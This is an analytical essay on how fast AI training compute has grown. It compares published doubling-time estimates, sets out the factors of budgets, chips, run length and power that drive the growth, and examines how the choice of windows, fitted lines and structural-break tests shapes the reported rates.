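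Splitting the data can mislead badly, as one of their comparisons shows. To find out why their doubling time was longer than OpenAI's, they divided their data at AlphaZero in December 2017. Compute doubled every 3.7 months from AlexNet to AlphaZero, close to OpenAI's figure, and every 4.5 months afterwards. Yet over the whole period it doubled every 5.7 months, more slowly than in either part, because the second trend line starts about 20 times lower than the first one ends.

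The apparent twentyfold fall in training compute at the end of 2017 is probably due to the list including many more small systems after that date, with 62 in about four years compared with 31 in the previous five. Sevilla and colleagues considered two explanations for why their result differed from OpenAI's. Either a single trend slowed after 2017, or OpenAI had mixed a separate group of very large systems with the rest. They preferred the second, partly because they thought it fitted the later systems better. A change in the mix of systems on the list could also produce some of the same pattern.

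The change around 2010 holds up much better against these criticisms. It is too large to be the result of choosing a favourable date, since the early doubling time is nearly four times the later one and moving the boundary by two years hardly affects either. The estimated doubling time for notable systems since 2010 has also changed by less than a month while the sample has more than quadrupled. It was 5.6 months with 98 systems in 2022, 5.9 months with 333 systems in 2024, and 5.4 months with 428 systems in 2025. The 2025 figure comes from Epoch AI's regression, which gave growth of 4.7 times a year, although the text above it gives 4.4.

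Later data did not support the slower growth of the third era in the same way. Sevilla and colleagues had found that training compute for large-scale systems grew about 2.3 times a year from 2016 to 2022. When Epoch AI applied the old definition of large-scale to its larger dataset in 2024, it got 3.7 times a year. The comparison is imperfect because the new fit began in 2010, but Epoch AI's estimate for frontier systems after 2018 was even higher. The 10-month doubling time for the largest systems now seems to be a result of the small sample, or at most of a few unusual years.

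The documented spread of GPU training also provides some evidence for a change around 2010, independent of the compute estimates. It might have led someone who had never seen the graph to expect faster growth in compute. But it doesn't establish the year of the change. Sevilla and colleagues say that training large systems on GPUs was already common by 2010, while OpenAI's analysts say that using GPUs was uncommon before 2012. A gradual spread between 2005 and 2012 would be consistent with a break at almost any date near the end of that period.

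GPUs also explain only part of the growth. Switching to a faster kind of chip raises training compute once, in proportion to the gain in speed, but doesn't keep it doubling every six months for another fifteen years. Developers had to keep buying more chips to sustain that growth, and Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* identifies larger quantities of hardware as the most likely main driver of growth at the frontier since 2018. GPUs probably mattered because they made it worthwhile to spend more on training, and spending could then keep rising.

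Growth may instead have sped up smoothly, which would make any division into periods artificial. Epoch AI raises this possibility because growth was much slower before 2010 than after. The data since 2010 give it little support. Growth among frontier systems slowed, and when Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the data, an accelerating curve never fit better than a simple exponential. Smooth acceleration might still describe the decades before 2010, but the 19 systems from that period are too few to tell.

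So far, analysts have identified every change in the growth rate after it happened. A forecast by Epoch AI now allows a fairer test. The length of training runs for frontier language models has been growing about 1.4-fold a year, and Epoch AI expects this growth to stop at around nine months per run, because longer runs would not make economic sense. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027. If nothing else changes, growth in training compute would then fall from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year, and the doubling time would rise from 5.2 to 6.5 months. Epoch AI adds that developers could make up the difference by using more chips.

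## The case that budgets, chips and training time set the rate

Epoch AI bases its forecast for 2027 on the causes of growth, whereas the earlier arguments relied on a fitted line. Other analysts have applied the same reasoning to the whole trend. They argue that budgets, chips and training time together determine how fast training compute grows, and that there is no underlying rate to which growth must return.

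### The four factors in a training run

The training compute of a run is the product of four quantities:

C = N × P × U × D

Here N is the number of chips, P the peak number of operations each chip performs per second, U the share of that peak the chips achieve in practice, and D the length of the run in seconds. Epoch AI gives the example of a thousand Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can perform about 10^15 operations per second. Running at 30 per cent of their peak for two months, they perform about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

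Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Growth rates in orders of magnitude a year therefore add up, while yearly growth factors multiply. Epoch AI has estimated each factor for the largest systems since 2018:

| Factor | Growth per year | OOM per year |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 times | 0.23 |
| Peak speed per chip | 1.41 times | 0.15 |
| Share of peak achieved | 1.1 times | 0.04 |
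| Training time | 1.53 times | 0.18 |
| All four together | 4.0 times | 0.60 |

A direct fit to training compute gives growth of 4.2 times a year. The two results differ slightly because Epoch AI doesn't have the same details for every system. The estimate for utilization, the share of peak performance achieved, comes from only 22 systems, and Epoch AI leaves it out of its breakdown. Another dataset supports the chip figures. Multiplying growth in the number of chips by growth in their speed gives 2.4 times a year, and Epoch AI finds that the performance of leading AI supercomputers has grown 2.5 times a year since 2019.

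The equation is true by definition, so it yields testable predictions only when combined with assumptions about how fast each factor can grow and how far. For example, a developer that already achieves 30 per cent of peak performance can raise utilization by at most a factor of 3.3.

### From budgets to a growth rate

The number of chips depends on what a developer spends and what each chip costs. With a hardware budget B and a price p per chip, N = B/p, and the equation becomes

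C = B × (P/p) × U × D

where P/p is the performance that a dollar buys.

Recent figures are available for three of these factors. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), capital spending by the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, has been growing by about 70 per cent a year. Epoch AI also estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips bought 45 per cent more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, without adjusting for inflation. Training runs for frontier language models have become about 1.4 times longer each year. If the largest run takes a constant share of the spending and utilization does not change, training compute grows by

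1.70 × 1.45 × 1.4 ≈ 3.5 times a year.

The table below repeats the calculation with some of the factors held fixed.

| What keeps growing | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Spending, performance per dollar and run length | 3.5 times | 6.7 months |
| Spending and performance per dollar | 2.5 times | 9.2 months |
| Performance per dollar and run length | 2.0 times | 11.7 months |
| Performance per dollar only | 1.45 times | 22 months |

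The third row comes close to Heim's 11.5 months only by coincidence, since budgets did grow in the years that dominate his dataset. The last row is worth comparing with the years before 2010, when training compute doubled about every 21 months. CSET cites estimates that compute per dollar has doubled about every 28 months (2.3 years) since the 1940s, which is within the margin of error of that 21-month estimate. Falling prices may therefore explain most of the growth before 2010, with budgets and training times rising only slowly.

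The worked example is rough. Capital spending also pays for buildings, power and chips that serve customers. Some of it adds no computing power this year, and the chip analyst Dylan Patel told the Dwarkesh Podcast that a lot of the money is for setting up later capacity. Performance per dollar also rises unevenly. It grew only 6 per cent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then at a rate close to doubling every year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

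Compute growth can also be estimated from what AI developers spend on computing. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts this spending's growth at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. These companies mostly rent their chips, so their bills already include the cost of longer training runs, and multiplying by run length would count it twice. If performance per dollar rises 45 per cent a year, their compute would grow 4.4 to 5.8 times a year. That range includes the fivefold annual growth of frontier training compute, but it is probably too high for 2026, when hourly GPU rental prices rose by about 30 per cent.

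Training compute can outgrow performance per dollar only if budgets rise, runs get longer or utilization improves. If runs lengthen 1.4-fold a year, developers would have to increase their hardware budgets about 2.5-fold a year to sustain fivefold annual growth in compute, or roughly 8,000-fold in a decade. Heim's slower rate, a doubling every 11.5 months, would require budgets to grow 42 per cent a year if training time stayed fixed, or about 33-fold in a decade. No economy grows nearly that fast, so Heim's rate could not last indefinitely unless chips improved much faster than they do now.

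### Early arguments from cost

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, made a similar calculation within two months of OpenAI's first analysis. He assumed that compute doubled every 3.5 months and that its price fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years, and concluded that the cost of the largest experiments was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. AlphaGo Zero had cost perhaps $10 million. At that pace, a private company would be spending $20 billion on a single experiment, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, in 3.5 to 4.5 years. The American government would be spending $200 billion, or 1 per cent of GDP, in five to six years. Specialized chips that cut costs a thousandfold would delay these points by only three or four years.

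Carey made a small mistake in combining the rates. He treated 0.97, the number of years compute took to grow tenfold, as the number of tenfold increases per year. With this corrected, costs rise tenfold every 1.05 to 1.3 years and reach his spending limits three to six months sooner. His conclusion does not depend on such details, because at these rates even a budget ten times larger would pay for little more than a year of further growth.

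OpenAI's analysts had presented the trend as a reason to prepare for much more capable systems. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, thought the same data could as easily support the opposite conclusion. If compute had been growing faster than people realized, they had overestimated both how much progress each increase brought and how long the increases could continue. He pointed out that in other fields, such as drug development, people usually see rapidly rising research spending as a bad sign. His claim about progress assumes that compute is a main cause of it, but his claim about how long the increases could continue depends only on their cost.

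In January 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of CSET estimated when cost would limit the growth of training compute. They extended OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling trend at then-current cloud prices of about $450 per petaflop/s-day. On that trend, the largest training run would cost more than the $3.5 billion National Ignition Facility by October 2022 and more than American GDP by June 2026. Even if the compute that a dollar buys doubled every two years, the GDP date would move only to May 2027, because falling prices would offset just one-seventh of the growth in compute.

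They also estimated that by the end of 2025 a single training run that kept to the trend would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. If they had underestimated the supply of chips tenfold, the trend could have continued for only one more year. Coordinating the chips was also a problem. When a model is too large for one processor, several processors must constantly exchange results, and at large enough scales this traffic can slow training down. Some experts doubted that developers could spread the training of language models over many more chips than they already did.

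Lohn and Musser were right that the 3.4-month trend could not last, and suspected it had already ended. If it had continued, a training run as large as Grok 4's would have come in about September 2022, nearly three years before xAI released the system. Training compute kept growing exponentially, but more slowly, and the difficulty of coordinating chips limited it less than some had feared. Megatron-Turing, one of the largest language models of 2021, used 4,480 GPUs, while xAI later built a cluster of more than 100,000 to train Grok 3.

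Slower growth postpones the cost limit considerably. If training GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020 and performance per dollar improves by 45 per cent a year, compute growing fivefold a year would lead to a trillion-dollar training run around 2030. With compute doubling every 11.5 months, that would happen around 2055. The cost argument can therefore be decisive against a 3.4-month doubling time but of little help in judging whether an 11.5-month one could last another twenty years.

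### Limits on run length, chips and power

The limit on training time comes from competition. A developer that starts later can use better chips and algorithms, so beyond a certain length a run would lose to a shorter one that finishes on the same day. Suppose that chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g. A run of D years must then start with technology that is worse by a factor of e^(−gD) than what is available at the end, and what it achieves is proportional to

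D × e^(−gD),

which is largest when D = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold. This makes g = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.4, and the best length is about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

The result depends heavily on the assumed pace of improvement, and faster progress shortens the best run. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) had put the limit at 14 to 15 months. Epoch AI's central estimate is that frontier developers will reach the limit in 2027, with a 90 per cent interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

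Chip supply is already tight. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor into one unit, rather than the processors themselves. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported that even the nearly $700 billion in capital spending expected that year was not buying enough computing power to meet demand. In November, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* still reported that demand exceeded supply and that one company in Taiwan made almost all AI chips. Yet production can rise quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the computing power of Google's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

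Power and buildings take longer. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. The company internally forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. Epoch AI estimates that one gigawatt of AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, so growing from 1.9 to 12 gigawatts would cost about $380 billion. The companies that OpenAI rents from would have to provide most of that money.

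In 2025 Epoch AI argued that the time needed to build such things would itself slow growth. The returns on a thousandfold increase in compute are too uncertain for investors to pay for it all at once. They are more likely to pay for a tenfold increase, wait to see what the resulting products earn, and then decide on the next one. Each step also takes longer than the one before, because larger investments run into slower kinds of construction:

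| What a developer must do | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | under $30 million | about 0 years |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 years |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

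Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time. OpenAI's computing hardware was worth over $15 billion at the time, and its value was growing 2.2-fold a year. That growth would have led to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay it to around 2035.

The mechanism is plausible, but the size of its effect is uncertain. The same article puts the added delay at a year in one place and eight months in another, and says it could be as little as four months. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when such projects normally take one to two years. The argument also concerns a company's total computing power, and Epoch AI expected that developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of that total. So far OpenAI's spending on compute has sped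 up. Its president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

Company decisions can also change when training runs happen. OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August 2026, although no shortage of chips or money forced it to.

### A rising share of the world's chips

Frontier developers have also increased their computing power by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. The five best-equipped developers probably used less than half.

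If two companies with 20 per cent of the world's computing power quadruple their own every year while the world's total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80 per cent within five. After that they can grow only about as fast as the world's supply. Epoch AI calculated that sustaining fourfold growth would then require capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thought this feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

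These estimates cover all of a company's computing. Compute for a single training run could grow faster for a while if the company gave it a larger share of its chips, but that share also cannot exceed 100 per cent. Training time, utilization, the developer's share of the world's chips and the run's share of the developer's chips can add to compute growth only temporarily. Once they stop rising, growth depends on performance per dollar and total spending.

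Spending is already straining the hyperscalers' finances. Their capital spending is growing about 70 per cent a year, while their operating cash flow is growing only about 23 per cent, according to Epoch AI figures cited in The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. On those trends, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Amazon had $1.2 billion left after capital spending in the year to March 2026, down from about $26 billion a year earlier (The Next Web, 2026).

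Analysts expect hyperscalers' capital spending to stop growing after 2027. Vanguard's chart *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows it rising from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026 and $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying at about that level until 2030. If training runs had also stopped getting longer by then, performance per dollar would be the only remaining source of growth in the worked example, and training compute would double every 22 months. But analysts' recent forecasts have been much too low. Between January and July 2026, they raised their forecast for that year's spending from about $485 billion to $730 billion.

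### Why fast growth could continue

AI companies' revenue could keep rising fast enough to pay for larger training runs. Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Carey and the CSET analysts compared training costs with research budgets and government projects. They made little allowance for the possibility that revenue from AI systems would soon help pay for training the next ones.

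Developers can also borrow against future revenue. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* (2026) reports that lenders have since committed nearly $50 billion in debt. About $35 billion pays for Google's TPU systems, which Anthropic will lease for five years, and $15 billion pays for data centres at five sites. Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

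However, most of this debt depends on suppliers' credit. Broadcom, which helps make the TPUs, has promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of it if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charge 5.75 per cent on most of the backed debt and 8.5 per cent on the part without backing. Some of the difference reflects the order in which lenders are repaid, but they clearly want more for relying on Anthropic alone. Suppliers can back only so much debt, and a fall in AI revenue would hurt them at the same time as their customers.

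Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that the trends in compute, investment, chips and energy can all feasibly continue until 2030. It lists changes in investor sentiment, strict regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons they might not. This is compatible with the argument from lead times, which predicts slower growth rather than a halt, but the two differ on how soon physical limits will matter.

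Total compute could also grow steadily even if the factors behind it do not. If the four growth rates vary independently, their ups and downs partly cancel. For example, if each typically varies by 0.1 OOM from year to year, their sum varies by about 0.2, not 0.4. Developers can also substitute one factor for another, such as by using more chips when they cannot train for longer. There is some evidence that different combinations of factors can produce similar overall growth. When Epoch AI narrowed its analysis from the ten largest systems to the five largest, the number of chips accounted for 48 per cent of the growth instead of 40, but the overall growth rate did not change significantly.

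This is a good reason not to expect growth to collapse whenever one factor reaches its limit. It is a weaker reason when a common cause, such as a loss of investor confidence, affects several factors at once. Substitution also becomes more expensive as more factors reach their limits. If training time stopped growing, spending in the worked example would have to rise by about 140 per cent a year, up from 70, to keep compute growing at the same pace. Compute growth has been fairly steady since 2018, but it is about twice as fast as Heim's 11.5-month doubling time implies.

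## How the figure changes with the start year, the end year and the dates in between

If budgets, chips and training time set the growth rate, a single doubling time for 1957 to 2021 combines many years of slow growth with a few of fast growth. The figure depends on the method used to combine them.

### Three ways to calculate a long-run rate

The simplest method divides the rise in the logarithm of compute from one system to a later one by the years between them. The result depends heavily on the choice of systems. AlexNet and GPT-3 imply a doubling time of 4.8 months. DETR, a system that locates objects in images, was published two days before GPT-3, and Epoch AI's list of notable systems puts its training compute at 4.0 × 10^20 FLOP. Replacing GPT-3 with DETR raises the doubling time to 9.4 months.

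A longer window makes the doubling time less sensitive to the choice of end system, but the choice still matters over fifteen years. The oldest system on the same list is a small image-recognition network from May 2010. Compute doubled every 4.5 months between that network and Grok 4, every 5.2 months between it and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, and every 6.0 months between it and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The three later systems came out within two months of each other in 2025.

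One can instead average the growth rate over time, so that each period counts in proportion to its length. Heim's figures cover 55 years at 0.201 OOM a year and about 9.5 at 0.583, so the average is

(55 × 0.201 + 9.5 × 0.583) / 64.5 ≈ 0.257 OOM a year,

or a doubling every 14.1 months. Averaging the two doubling times directly would give 16.3 months, but that is a mistake, because total growth depends on the rates and a doubling time is the inverse of a rate.

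This average leaves out any jump between the two trend lines. Including a thirtyfold jump in 2012 would shorten the doubling time to 12.9 months, which is still longer than Heim's figure.

The remaining method is the log-linear fit, which Heim presumably used. It uses every system in the dataset, so it depends much less on any one of them than the two-system method does, but it does not weight every year equally.

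### How a fitted line weights the years

A least-squares slope is itself an average of two-system calculations. Heckman (2023), in *Theil Interpretation of Regression*, credits the formula to a 1950 work by the econometrician Henri Theil. Take every possible pair of systems, calculate the growth rate bᵢⱼ between them, and weight it by the square of the time that separates them:

b = Σ (tⱼ − tᵢ)² bᵢⱼ / Σ (tⱼ − tᵢ)²

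A pair of systems forty years apart therefore counts 1,600 times as much as a pair one year apart.

The same slope is also a weighted average of the growth rates between neighbouring systems, as Yitzhaki (1996), in *On Using Linear Regressions in Welfare Economics*, pointed out. He was worried about regressions on income, where high-income groups can dominate the result without the analyst intending it. In a compute trend, dates take the place of incomes. With the systems in order of date, and bᵢ as the growth rate from system i to the next one, the slope is

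b = Σ wᵢbᵢ, where wᵢ = (tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ) × Σⱼ﹥ᵢ (tⱼ − t̄) / Σⱼ (tⱼ − t̄)²

The inner sum in the numerator runs over all systems later than i, and t̄ is the average date. To derive the formula, write each system's log compute as the first system's value plus all the steps up to that system, and substitute this into the usual expression for the slope. Each step then appears once for every later system, multiplied by that system's distance from the average date. The weights are positive and add up to one. (The version printed in Heckman's slides lacks the factor tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ, without which they generally would not.)

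The inner sum equals the number of systems up to and including i, times the number after i, times the gap between the two groups' average dates, divided by n. A year gets a large weight if many systems lie far from it on both sides. The weight per year is greatest at the average date and falls to zero at both ends of the window. Growth in the late 1950s or in the last few months of the window therefore hardly affects a fit that starts in 1957.

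### An invented example

A small invented dataset illustrates these effects. Its two growth rates and numbers of systems come from Heim, but its dates are made up. It has 12 systems spaced five years apart from 1957 to 2012, and 45 more spaced 0.2 years apart from 2012.2 to 2021. Compute doubles every 18.0 months until 2012 and every 6.2 months afterwards, with no jump between the periods and no scatter around the trend.

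A single line through these 57 points gives a doubling time of 14.5 months, close to the time average of 14.2 months for the same dates. Although 45 of the 57 systems come after 2012, growth after 2012 gets only 12.5 per cent of the weight. In 990 of the 1,596 pairs of systems, both systems come from the later period, but they are so close together in time that these pairs get less than 2 per cent of the weight. Pairs with one system from each period get 93 per cent. Adding many recent systems to a dataset therefore does little to make a long-run fit describe recent growth.

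The table shows how the single fit changes with the dates. The underlying doubling times are 18.0 and 6.2 months in every row.

| Version of the invented data | Doubling time from one line |
|---|---|
| As described, 1957 to 2021 | 14.5 months |
| Starting in 1972 | 13.4 months |
| Starting in 1987 | 11.3 months |
| Ending in 2016 | 16.5 months |
| Continuing at the same rate to 2026 | 12.8 months |
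| Thirtyfold (1.5 OOM) jump after 2012 | 12.8 months |
| Eleven of the 12 early systems moved to 1987–2012 | 13.4 months |
| The same move, plus the thirtyfold jump | 11.5 months |

Moving the start from 1957 to 1987 shortens the doubling time by more than three months, because it removes thirty years of slow growth. A later end year also shortens it. Growth sped up only once, in 2012, but an analyst who repeated the fit in 2016, 2021 and 2026 would get 16.5, 14.5 and 12.8 months, and might conclude that growth was still speeding up. If growth continued at the same pace, the fit would reach 11.5 months in 2030 and keep falling towards 6.2.

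A jump steepens the fitted line because nearly all the weight in the fit falls on pairs of systems on opposite sides of the jump. A jump alone would have to be almost 900-fold to bring the doubling time in the original example down to 11.5 months. But the dates of the early systems also matter. The last two rows keep one system in 1957 and place the other eleven every two and a half years from 1987 to 2012. These new dates and a thirtyfold jump together reproduce Heim's figure.

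Heim's real dates may be quite different, and other combinations would give the same result. The example shows only that his three doubling times are compatible even if compute did not double every 11.5 months in any period.

An error in a single system's compute value matters much less. If the 1957 value were ten times higher, the fitted doubling time would lengthen only from 11.5 months to about 11.6. The oldest system has more influence on the fit than any other, but it is only one of 57. An error shared by the early systems matters more, because it affects the fit in the same way as a jump in compute. Multiplying all 12 early values by ten would lengthen the doubling time to 12.4 months, and dividing them by ten would shorten it to 10.7.

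### What other windows give in the real data

Sevilla and colleagues repeated their fit over many date ranges. The table shows their results for systems of all sizes, though they left out a few with unusually low compute.

| Window | Systems | Doubling time | 95% interval | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2009 | 19 | 21.3 months | 16.2 to 31.3 | 0.77 |
| 1952–2011 | 26 | 19.6 months | 15.6 to 25.0 | 0.83 |
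| 2010–2022 | 98 | 5.6 months | 5.0 to 6.2 | 0.70 |
| 2012–2022 | 91 | 5.7 months | 4.9 to 6.7 | 0.58 |
| 2010–2016 | 20 | 5.3 months | 3.9 to 8.5 | 0.55 |
| 2016–2022 | 79 | 6.7 months | 4.9 to 10.0 | 0.33 |
| Sept 2012–Dec 2017 | 31 | 3.7 months | 2.8 to 6.2 | 0.48 |
| Dec 2017–Feb 2022 | 62 | 4.5 months | 3.3 to 7.1 | 0.36 |
| Sept 2012–Feb 2022 | 93 | 5.7 months | 4.9 to 6.8 | 0.60 |

None of these intervals includes 11.5 months. The two early windows give longer doubling times, and the seven later windows shorter ones. In this dataset, only a window that spans the change around 2010 can give a figure near Heim's.

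The last three rows show the split at AlphaZero, where the fitted line drops twentyfold, making growth look slower over the whole period than in either part. The line before AlphaZero rises by about 5 orders of magnitude, from 10^16 to 10^21 FLOP. The next line starts at 5 × 10^19 FLOP and rises by 3.3 orders of magnitude. Subtracting the drop of 1.3 between them leaves a net increase of 7.0 orders of magnitude in 9.4 years, or a doubling every 4.8 months, which is already slower than in either part.

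If the systems were evenly spread within each part, pairs with one system on each side of AlphaZero, and so on each side of the drop, would get about 86 per cent of the weight in the single fit. The fit would then give a doubling time of about 5.3 months. That is close to the published 5.7 months, given that the real systems are unevenly spread and the published levels are rounded. Without the drop, the same calculation gives 4.1 months, which is between the figures for the two parts, as expected.

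Compute doubled faster both before and after AlphaZero than over the whole period, even when large-scale systems are excluded. Among regular-scale systems, it doubled every 4.5 months before AlphaZero and every 4.2 months after it, but every 5.7 months overall. Among large-scale systems, it doubled every 3.0 months before AlphaZero and every 8.7 months after it, but every 10.7 months overall.

Splitting the data at 2016 instead removes the puzzle. Compute doubled every 5.3 months before 2016 and every 6.7 months after it, and the figure for all of 2010 to 2022, 5.6 months, lies between them. The later trend line starts about three times higher than the earlier one ends, so there is no drop to explain. The same dataset can give a doubling time of 3.7 or 5.3 months for the period before the late 2010s, depending on where the data are split and whether they start in 2010 or 2012.

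The end year matters as well. Epoch AI's doubling time for notable systems since 2010 is 7.2 months if the data end in June 2020 and 5.9 months if they end in May 2024. For frontier systems, the later end date instead lengthens the doubling time, from 4.3 to 5.0 months, because it includes more of the slower growth after 2018. Small changes to a recent start year matter less. Epoch AI got very similar results for frontier systems when it began its analysis in 2017, 2018 or 2019.

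No published study appears to fit a single line to the later datasets from the 1950s on. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* describes a public database that starts in 1950, but the institute's main trend estimates start in 2010. Such a line can be roughly reconstructed from the two that Sevilla and colleagues fitted, one to systems before 2010 and one to systems after. If their 19 early systems were evenly spread over the decades, a single line through all 117 systems would give a doubling time of about 13 months. If the early systems were concentrated later in that period, with an average date of 1990, the doubling time would be about 12 months. The larger dataset therefore probably gives a figure close to Heim's, but the dates of the 19 early systems alone could change it by a month.

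### Testing one line against two

R², the share of the variation in log compute that a fitted line accounts for, is a common measure of fit but a poor guide to whether growth was constant. In the original version of the invented example, a single straight line has an R² of 0.95 even though the growth rate nearly triples in 2012. When compute rises by sixteen orders of magnitude, almost any rising line accounts for most of the variation.

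R² also tends to rise with the length of the window. In the split at AlphaZero, the single line through all the points has an R² of 0.60, while the separate lines before and after it have 0.48 and 0.36, even though two separate lines can never fit the same points worse than one line does. The single line's R² is higher because there is more total variation over nine years than over four or five.

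A better approach compares the errors directly. The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test in 1960. One fits a single line to all n systems and adds up the squared vertical distances to get S₁. Then one fits separate lines before and after a chosen date and adds up the squared distances to get S₂. The test statistic is

F = [(S₁ − S₂) / 2] / [S₂ / (n − 4)]

The 2 is there because the second line has its own level and slope, and the 4 is the total number of coefficients in the two lines. The manual for the statistics software Stata describes an equivalent test, which adds terms to a single line that take effect only from the break date and checks whether they are zero. If the level and slope did not change, F should be around 1. With 57 systems, it would exceed about 3.2 by chance one time in twenty.

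Whether a sample as small as Heim's is enough to detect a change in the growth rate depends on how widely the systems scatter around the trend. In the invented example, every point lies on one of the two lines, so S₂ is zero, and S₁ is 42.5. If random scatter of a typical factor of ten (one order of magnitude) is added, F averages about 23, and the test would almost always detect the change. The notable systems in Epoch AI's 2024 analysis scatter more, by about 1.8 orders of magnitude. With that much scatter, F would average about 8, and the test would sometimes miss a near-tripling of the growth rate.

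The F test assumes that systems scatter equally before and after the break. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, recommends a Wald test, which can allow for unequal scatter. For the slope alone, this test divides the squared difference between the two slopes by the sum of their squared standard errors. With standard errors estimated from Sevilla and colleagues' intervals, the result is about 110 for the change at 2010 and about 0.5 for the split at AlphaZero. There is therefore no sign that the growth rate changed at AlphaZero, although the level did.

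These tests assume that the analyst picked the date before seeing the data, but analysts picked 2010 afterwards. The usual remedy is to calculate the statistic for every possible date and take the largest. The largest of many values is often high by chance, so the threshold must be higher. For a change in both level and slope, the 5 per cent threshold for F rises from about 3 to about 6. For a change in one coefficient, Hansen gives a 1 per cent threshold of 12.16 for the Wald statistic, and the value here, 110, is about nine times that. The calculation is rough, and the early standard error rests on only 19 systems, but the calculation would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion.

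The search for a break cannot cover every date. Hansen advises leaving out the first and last 15 per cent of the observations as candidate dates, because a line fitted to only a few points at either end can have almost any slope. In Sevilla and colleagues' dataset, 16 per cent of the systems come from before 2010, so 2010 is nearly the earliest break that the rule permits. The test can therefore detect a change in growth around 2010, but not whether growth also changed in 1975 or 1995.

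Even the higher thresholds can be too lenient. In one of Hansen's examples, which used quarterly data on the American economy from 1960 to 2011, the chance of getting so large a statistic without a break was 0.8 per cent under the standard thresholds, but 10.6 per cent when he simulated the test. He concludes that the test finds far too many breaks in small samples, and 57 systems is a much smaller sample than about 200 quarters. The standard thresholds also assume that the explanatory variable keeps the same average and spread throughout, which a calendar date does not. Simulating the test with the real publication dates would deal with both problems.

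Log compute may not return to any fixed line. If one company's large increase permanently raises the level from which everyone else continues, the series will wander, and a wandering series can easily look like a line with breaks. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, counts methods for telling these two cases apart among the field's three main advances of the preceding fifteen years. The distinction also affects how to estimate the average growth rate. Least squares is the right choice when systems scatter independently around a fixed line. But if each change is permanent, the total growth from the first date to the last gives a better estimate of the average rate, and the dates in between add no information about it. The record before 2010 is too sparse to tell which case applies.

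### The penalty for extra breaks

Adding adjustable numbers to a curve never makes its best fit worse. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) corrects for this by adding a penalty of ln n for each adjustable number, where n is the number of systems. Lower scores are better. The penalty per adjustable number is 4.0 points with 57 systems and 5.8 with 333.

In 2024 Epoch AI used this criterion to compare a straight line with a line that bends once, a line that bends and jumps, and a smoothly accelerating curve. The straight line scored best for notable systems since 2010. The bent line scored 6 points worse and the line with a jump 9 points worse. A conventional significance test on the same fits gave the bent line a p-value of about 0.01, which many researchers would have reported as a discovery. But Epoch AI had chosen the break date that gave the best fit, and the data barely constrained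 that date. The best estimate was December 2018, with a 90 per cent interval from November 2013 to October 2023.

For frontier systems, however, the same method strongly supports a bent line over a straight one. The bent line won by 38 points, or by 21 without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, and it won in all 1,000 resampled datasets. Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, had reached a similar conclusion from an earlier version of the data. He kept only systems with at least a tenth of the previous record holder's compute, and found that a line with a slowdown fitted them far better than a straight one. Epoch AI puts the difference at 32 points. Lohn also noted that the gap between successive GPT models had roughly doubled each time, from about 250 days to 500 and then to 1,000.

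Cross-validation is a reasonable alternative to BIC, and Epoch AI used both. It fits the model to nine-tenths of the systems, measures the error on the remaining tenth, and repeats this until every system has been left out once. For frontier systems, both methods supported a break. For the largest systems from Google DeepMind, a line with a jump had a BIC 34 points better than the straight line's but a larger error on the systems left out, so Epoch AI kept the straight line.

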